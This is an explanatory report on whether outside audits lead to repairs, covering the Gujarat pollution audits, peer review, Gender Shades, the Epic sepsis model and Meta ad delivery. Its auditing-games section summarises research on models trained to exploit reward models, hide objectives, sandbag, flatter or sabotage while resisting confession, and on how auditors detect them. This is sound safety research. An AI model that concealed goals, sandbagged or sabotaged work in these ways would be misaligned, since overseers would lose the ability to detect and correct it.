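Software and AI models differ most in how developers repair them. An ordinary security bug is in particular lines of code. For example, a program might copy a user's text into memory without checking its length, which lets an attacker overwrite important data by sending text that is too long. A programmer can add a length check, then confirm that the new version rejects the text that broke the old one. Patches sometimes miss a second route to the same fault or break another feature, but programmers can usually find the reason in the code.

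A language model's answers come from billions of learned numbers, each of which affects many different answers, so no single line contains a wrong voting deadline. A developer can train the model further on corrected examples or give it a standing instruction, and either change alters the probability of many answers. A chatbot that gave the wrong deadline in 10% of conversations might then give it in 2%. The developer can also add a filter to block bad answers, but the filter stops only those it detects and leaves the model unchanged.

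Checking the repair becomes a statistical problem. If the chatbot still fails 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that 20 new attempts will all succeed, so a tester could easily conclude that the fault is gone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. Conventional software has a similar problem. Maillart and colleagues cite the rule that testing time grows in inverse proportion to the target failure rate, so a rate of one in a billion takes about a billion tests. But a programmer who understands a particular bug can often show with far fewer tests that a patch removes it.

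A change that improves a model where people tested it can make it worse elsewhere. Suppose 20% of the questions put to a chatbot are about voting, and it gets 10% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.6%. If extra training cuts the error rate on voting questions to 1% but raises the rate on other questions to 5%, the overall rate rises to 4.2%. The outside testers who reported the voting errors would see a successful repair. To notice the damage, the developer has to rerun a broad set of tests after each change, including tests unrelated to the complaint.

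Flaws are also harder to count in an AI model than in software. A software bounty pays the first person to report a bug, and engineers can usually tell whether two reports have the same cause. Two prompts that both produce a wrong deadline may reflect one weakness in the model or two. An organiser who counts successful prompts could report hundreds of findings that a single change would fix, or count several failures that need separate repairs as one finding. The exponent of 1.10 therefore has no clear equivalent for a model.

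The evidence from software applies directly to the conventional code around a model. Login systems, databases and the tools that connect a chatbot to other computers have ordinary bugs that programmers can patch in the usual way. A developer can sometimes move a task out of the model, for instance by making the chatbot look up voting deadlines in an official database. An error in the database can then be corrected exactly, though the model may still misread or ignore what it retrieves.

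### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and send the results to the plant and the regulator. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

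The regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' certificates, but everyone involved considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into a reformed group of 233 and a comparison group of 240 that kept the old system. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes in the reformed group:

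- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

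The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the comparison plants and found that audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

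The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the result doesn't merely reflect better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the particulate readings in audits still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

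The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. If pollution followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle of the range that cut its pollution by this much would become cleaner than 58% of plants.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits.

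Few studies of scrutiny use a randomised comparison to trace its effects from the auditors' reports to the harm itself. But the comparison plants were audited too, so the trial shows that independent auditing works better than auditing controlled by the audited firm. It doesn't show how much either improves on no audit. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, though other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. A developer or government that copies only one of the changes can't count on the same result. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not hold in other industries or countries.

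For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a common fund that pays auditors, an outside body that assigns them, and a second team that repeats a random sample of their tests. The second team would need the same version of the model and would have to run each test enough times to tell a false report from chance variation. If only two or three firms had the skill to examine an advanced model, random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

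The trial also relied on agreed measurements and a regulator that punished bad results, and AI lacks both. Each pollutant in Gujarat had a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, whereas people still disagree about what counts as a fair or safe answer from a chatbot. If an AI developer faces no penalty, an honest audit might produce accurate reports but change little else. Even in Gujarat, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them.

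### Whether peer review improves papers

Journals send manuscripts to outside experts to choose what to publish and to improve it. Fletcher and Fletcher (2011) write in *The effectiveness of journal peer review* that journals have justified their practices "mainly by tradition and argument". They call for evidence that review improves outcomes, such as the quality of published papers, and note that study findings are hard to generalise because journals, reviewers and editors differ so much.

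In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) asked experts to score 111 papers that the journal had accepted on 34 features, before and after review and editing. The average score rose by 0.23 points from 3.5 on a five-point scale. The papers discussed their limitations better and drew more cautious conclusions, and the weaker papers improved most. The study had no comparison group of papers that skipped review, so some of the gain might have come from authors rereading their own work. It also couldn't separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'.

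Jefferson and colleagues (2007) reviewed 28 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, in *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*. They found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research. Two studies suggested that it makes papers more readable and better reported, but Jefferson and colleagues doubted that this would hold widely. The lack of evidence doesn't show that peer review fails, and many of the studies asked a narrower question, such as whether journals should hide authors' names from reviewers.

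One trial of that kind, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, with the authors' names removed from one randomly chosen copy. Reviews of the anonymous copies scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.1 for the others. The scores rated only the reviews, though better reviews may lead to better papers.

A later trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* measured the quality of the papers themselves. Researchers randomised 129 manuscripts, and all received ordinary review. Some also went to a statistician, and for some the editors suggested that reviewers use a reporting checklist. Adding the statistician improved the papers on the scale that Goodman and colleagues had used, but suggesting a checklist had no clear effect. As in Gujarat, the trial compared two forms of scrutiny and had no group without scrutiny.

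Other studies have compared versions of the same paper. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, by Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, did so for journals that publish their reviews. Most of the changes reviewers requested improved the reports, but reviewers also overlooked missing details about how the trials had worked. Some asked for analyses that the researchers hadn't planned, which raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025) describes a larger comparison, of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The journal published 156, and 128 other journals published the rest. On average, the abstracts improved in 0.9 of the aspects that the researchers scored. Neither study could show what the authors would have changed without review.

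The closest parallel to journal peer review in AI is expert review of a risk report, a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are and why. Like journal reviewers, the experts may get the developer to admit uncertainty and soften a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. This helps readers, and a more candid report might lead the developer to delay a release. But journal reviewers seldom repeat the experiment, and experts who see only the risk report can't discover test results that the developer left out.

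The Spanish trial suggests choosing reviewers with skills the rest of the panel lacks. A panel of machine-learning researchers assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably gain more from adding a virologist than from using a longer checklist.

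## Experiments in which auditors search for planted faults

When outside reviewers find nothing wrong with an AI model, the model may be sound or the reviewers may have missed something. In an auditing game, researchers remove this doubt by planting a fault in a model and counting how many auditors find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these experiments, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four teams investigated a chatbot that the researchers had trained to exploit its reward model, a second AI model that scores a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models can give high scores for the wrong reasons, and the chatbot's hidden objective was to earn high scores whether or not its answers suited the user.

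Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the chatbot from a model that anyone can download. They followed the same three stages of training, with some changes of technique:

1. Train the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places.
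2. Train it to give answers that exploit these biases.
3. Use another AI model to press it for a confession, and train it not to give one.

The researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage. The rebuilt model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. The fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. The last stage of training had made it ineffective to ask the chatbot about its objective, and testers can't tell from its odd habits alone what connects them. A tester who keeps getting film recommendations might dismiss them as a quirk, whereas someone searching the training data could find a document that explains them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the other teams' success largely to samples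 of the training data.

The black-box team lacked both the training data and the model's weights, so we can't tell from its failure which of them it needed. It was also only one team, and may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The training data were unusually revealing, because the researchers had planted the objective partly by writing documents about it. When a fault arises by accident, the training data may contain no such documents.

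Black-box testers had some ways around the chatbot's training. When Marks and colleagues made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the results revealed something about the biases. When they made it continue a third-person text about an AI assistant, 11.4% did. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model, so a black-box method's success can depend on the details of training. The rebuilt model's activations did contain a pattern that appeared when it exploited a bias, but no game was run on that model, so it's unclear whether auditors would have made sense of the pattern.

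### Success rates of automated auditors

People can play a particular auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run many games. AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' chatbot in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to success. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

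Results from one model may not hold for others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, so there are four versions of each behaviour.

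The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
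|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

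In text completion, the model continues a passage without a chat format. With a forced opening, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The results also depend on how well the agent used its tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it, and it sometimes misread the right clue when a tool produced one, so a more capable auditor might get more out of the same access.

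The most successful techniques require more than ordinary product access. They count as black-box because they don't look inside the model, but a normal chat window doesn't let users force how the model's reply begins or drop the chat format. An outside tester with only ordinary access would be closer to the 35.5% in the table's first row. A developer could let testers use these techniques without giving them the weights.

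How the researchers trained a model affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles the flawed models that real auditors will meet.

### False alarms

AuditBench's agent always examined a model with a planted fault, so it could not wrongly flag a fault-free one. Other auditing games have included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not reliably distinguish models that concealed an ability from harmless ones.

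The auditor did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. The auditor, a researcher who does similar work in the company's real pre-release audits, used an automated tester and classified all five correctly within two hours. A reviewer who received only the tester's summaries and scores would have caught just one of the three saboteurs. The tester had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations.

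Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, planted faults in research instead of in a model. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Each record contained the code, the results and a log of the work. The 25 auditors had 90 minutes of working time per record, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. The organisers told them that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

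The auditors made 104 audits and did little better than guessing. When an audit of a sabotaged record was paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged record had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, with a wide uncertainty range of 37% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%. On average, an auditor fully identified only 17% of the flaws in a sabotaged record.

Results like these would be even less useful where sabotage is rare. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. If only 10 of 1,000 records were sabotaged, auditors with the same rates would flag about 5 of them, along with about 307 honest records, so fewer than 2% of the flagged records would be sabotaged.

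Adding auditors helped, but less than the detection formula from the section on beneficence predicts. The sabotaged records averaged between four and five audits each. If every flaw had the same 17% chance of discovery in each audit, the auditors together should have fully identified more than half of the 33 flaws. They fully identified 14 (42%), and no one even partly identified 16 others. Some flaws were evidently much harder to find than others. In one record, four of the five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two.

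AI auditors may already be better at finding planted flaws than people with AI assistance. In one study, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments, but the study was too small to rule out that its lead over AI-assisted people was due to chance.

### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*) tested whether an auditor without deeper access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power, by varying all three. They used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe is a small neural network that receives the information an auditor would have and gives a verdict. They trained it on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones.

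Access ran from the model's output alone, through the raw score behind that output, to the activations of its hidden layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. The layer nearest the output came first. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power meant the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe. Every combination of the three was a point on a grid. At each point, Goyal and colleagues trained the probe 64 times with different random settings and plotted the best score:

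P(access, data, computing power) = best score with those resources

A level curve joins points with the same score, like a contour line on a map. If a curve connects a point with deep access and little data to one with shallow access and plenty of data, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more data. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, deeper access doesn't help. The scores are specific to this kind of probe, and a better method might score higher with the same access and data.

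One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a hiring model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

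This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs, which the auditor can already see. Chance limits the estimate's accuracy. With 50 yes-or-no answers from each group and approval rates near one half, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.10, and halving that error takes four times as many answers. An auditor could make this comparison without a neural network, so the value of computing power here may partly reflect the choice of method.

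The auditor's level of access mattered most for detecting manipulated evidence, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the 59% in the sabotage study, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With the prediction alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing AUROC to about 0.69. The added access helped because the computation behind an answer is harder to fake than a plausible answer. More queries also improved detection, up to about 100 per model.

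Lie detection used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to decide whether a model's reply about the truth of a statement was a lie, without seeing the instruction that had told the model to be honest or to deceive. These are its average scores:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

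Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the probe's score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A probe given that one layer and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed a probe given 3,000 transcripts without it, so a developer could save an auditor a lot of data collection by sharing a single layer. But the results varied by model. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Deeper layers kept improving the score on Mistral's model, and more data could make up for missing layers.

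These scores depend on training the probe on the same kind of lie it has to detect. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and extra data often lowered the scores on these slightly. An auditor looking for an unknown form of deception won't have thousands of labelled examples of it, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

Deeper access could still be useful in other settings, despite the early levelling-off. The study stopped at activations. It didn't let auditors fine-tune the model or vary their access to training data, which seems to have been decisive in Marks and colleagues' game. The first two tasks used tiny models with five input features, so their figures can't be used to set an access requirement for a commercial chatbot, though they do support choosing the access to suit the question.

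### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training behind AuditBench changes a small, readable part of the model, while a natural fault might be more spread out. But researchers also train many of these models to conceal their faults, which makes them harder to audit than a chatbot that just has a voting deadline wrong. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the gains from auditing tools in such experiments carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

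The auditors also know that something is wrong, or may well be, which gives them a reason to keep searching when a reviewer of an ordinary product might stop. A more specific clue can help further. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom the model favoured. People outside a developer may have such clues from using a product, but none of these experiments tested that. Several relied on AI agents or a developer's own staff, so they are better evidence about methods and access than about what outsiders add.

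Most of the games stopped once the auditors had named the fault. Taylor and colleagues then removed their planted fault with further training, which was easier than detecting it. Shenoy and colleagues made no repairs, but they gave full credit only for a diagnosis precise enough that the proposed fix would resolve the flaw. Auditors often had little confidence in their correct diagnoses and listed wrong ones beside them, so a developer might not have known which to act on. No game tested whether a developer who received an accurate report would repair the fault.

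## Before-and-after studies of publicly audited systems

Researchers have tested commercial products, published the results and tested again later to find out whether companies repair real faults. In the best-known example, they tested software that analyses photographs of faces.

### Gender Shades

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. Each company sold its program as an online service that customers' software could send photographs to, so the researchers needed only the black-box access that any customer had.

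The study Gender Shades needed new test photographs because the usual collections contained few women and very few people with dark skin. Women made up as little as 22.5% of the faces in these collections, and darker-skinned people as little as 5.4%. Testing on such a collection can hide a high error rate for a group with few photographs. If darker-skinned women made up 2% of the photographs and a program got a third of them wrong, those mistakes would add less than one percentage point to its overall error rate.

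The replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, has 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Of those pictured, 44.6% are women and 46.4% have darker skin. The researchers grouped the faces by sex and skin type, which a dermatologist assessed, and calculated an error rate for each of the four groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru warned the vendors before publishing, as security researchers customarily do. On December 19, 2017, they sent the three companies the paper with company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on February 9, 2018, and the researchers presented the results at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, just in time for Buolamwini to show the new version's results at the conference. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii took 190.

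For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| | Named in first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
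| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

At the three named companies, error for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The audit probably caused at least part of the drop. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the largest improvement was in the group for which the audit had found the most errors. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, had error rates for that group similar to those the named companies had before the audit.

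But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in May 2017, so researchers cannot subtract their improvement from that of the named companies. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 31.4% all along, the estimated effect of the audit, based on comparing IBM with Amazon, would be IBM's whole improvement of 17.7 points. If Amazon's rate had fallen from 50% to 31.4% over the same period, the comparison would show no benefit from the audit.

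The two companies not named in the first audit also weren't a random sample of the industry. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. If Kairos had already begun to improve its software in response, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

The named companies could also have prepared for the second test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper explained how to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up study found 17.0%. IBM counted only answers in which the program was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. A customer whose software used all the answers would have seen results closer to those in the follow-up.

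Better results on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. A company that had fixed its gender classifier might still sell a face-matching program with this fault.

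*Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) keeps the 2018 results and adds an account of later events, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted. One of those events was IBM's effort to address the faults the audit had found, which had a harmful side effect. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had no chance to consent to this use.

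In June 2020, after protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners and members of Congress had cited Gender Shades when calling for restrictions, but the protests make it hard to tell how much the audit contributed. For people who feared police surveillance, these withdrawals probably mattered more than a lower error rate.

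### A health-risk score and its repair

Gender Shades tested its programs from outside and left the repairs to the companies. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, and they worked with its maker on the repair. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including each patient's score and later health, which is far more than a customer of a face analysis service can see.

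The program predicted each patient's medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so accurate cost forecasts understated how ill Black patients were. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

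They told the program's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758:

reduction in bias = (48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 84%

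This figure comes from a test on existing records. The company had already agreed to keep working with the researchers on a better product, but the paper did not report that any hospital was using one or that more Black patients had received care. The new version predicted health as well as costs, so it was likely to do well on a count of illnesses. Still, the test showed that the program could be repaired and that its main fault was the choice of what to predict. A tester who checked only how accurately the program forecast costs could have missed that fault.

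### The Epic sepsis model and its second version

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Doctors need to recognise sepsis early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

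In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the alert setting they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

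One suspected weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The model could therefore score well by following the doctor's judgement, and its warning would come too late to be useful.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the critics' concerns about method. Each hospital can adjust this version using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but staff saw only the second version's alerts. The table shows the range of results across the four systems when each version's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases before they met the formal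 definition.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits in which the patient developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. At Michigan's rates, about 41 of every 1,000 eligible visits would involve sepsis. The new version would flag about 25 of those, along with roughly 160 visits by patients who did not develop it. Michigan's figures also leave out the 30% of its sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the new model's scores in that situation.

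The comparison may make the new version look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert from the new version could prompt a doctor to place those orders, helping the prediction count as correct. The first version ran silently, so it could not prompt orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

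Outside scrutiny probably contributed to the improvement, because the published criticism preceded the new version and identified faults that Epic then addressed. How much it contributed is less clear. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula that Epic might have replaced anyway, and no one has compared Epic's model with a similar product that had not been validated by outsiders.

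Outside testing was also useful after the repair. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests of the second version gave an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86, and the four health systems broadly confirmed this. A hospital can therefore trust this claim more, but it still needs to test the model locally because performance varied so much.

The improved model helps only patients whose hospitals have switched to it. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study did not measure whether the second version saved lives.

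### Meta's ad delivery before and after a settlement

The companies named in Gender Shades released new versions of their systems within about six months. Facebook took much longer to change how it distributed advertisements. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. For years afterwards, ProPublica's reporters and other researchers kept finding discrimination in housing, employment and credit ads, even as the company pledged to fix the problems they had identified.

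Some of the discrimination came from Facebook's own algorithms. An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, but the platform decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click. Academic auditors placed pairs of ads aimed at the same balanced audience and found that the platform could still show an ad mostly to one race or sex. In 2019 Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and promised to change its advertising tools, but a later audit found that the bias persisted.

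The US government sued the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in the delivery of housing ads (US Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced the system's launch in January 2023 and its extension to US employment and credit ads that October.

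The system compares two sets of proportions. The first is each group's share of all the ad views on Meta, over the previous 30 days, among people eligible to see the ad. The second is the group's share of views of this particular ad. The settlement calls the difference between them variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible views − share of this ad's views|

If men and women each made up half of the eligible views, but women received 60% of an ad's views, the variance would be ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts Meta's automatic bids so that the ad appears more often to the underserved group or less often to the other. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%.

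Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only the access of an ordinary advertiser. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, university courses and insurance, and labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. They used half the pairs to measure delivery by race and half to measure it by sex. They targeted the two ads at separate audiences so that the ads wouldn't compete for the same people, and repeated each comparison on three audiences.

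Without the system, racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was usually under 5% even without the system. The researchers had no access to the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on, which favours the system. The raw shares don't depend on this estimate. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for an ordinary ad for a hair product, but 43–44% when the same ad carried the housing label.

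When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad instead, 55–60% of the people who saw it were Black. Meta had extended the system to those categories voluntarily, without the settlement's targets, and it seems to have had much less effect there.

The system made delivery more even, but ads with it on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less often. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because it makes outcomes more equal by reducing access for the group that had more, without increasing it for anyone else. They also tested splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

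The settlement allows levelling down because it counts views rather than people. By its measure, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. The settlement also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so a company could in theory exempt most views and still meet the target of 81% for race. Imana and his co-authors don't claim that Meta did this.

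The settlement's official reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, could not easily have discovered these problems. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the role, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. The old audits in Gujarat had some of the same weaknesses. Guidehouse repeatedly confirmed that Meta had met its targets, but it did so by recalculating figures from data that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no data on costs. In one report, Guidehouse said it had created an artificial dataset to supplement its analysis because it lacked disaggregated data.

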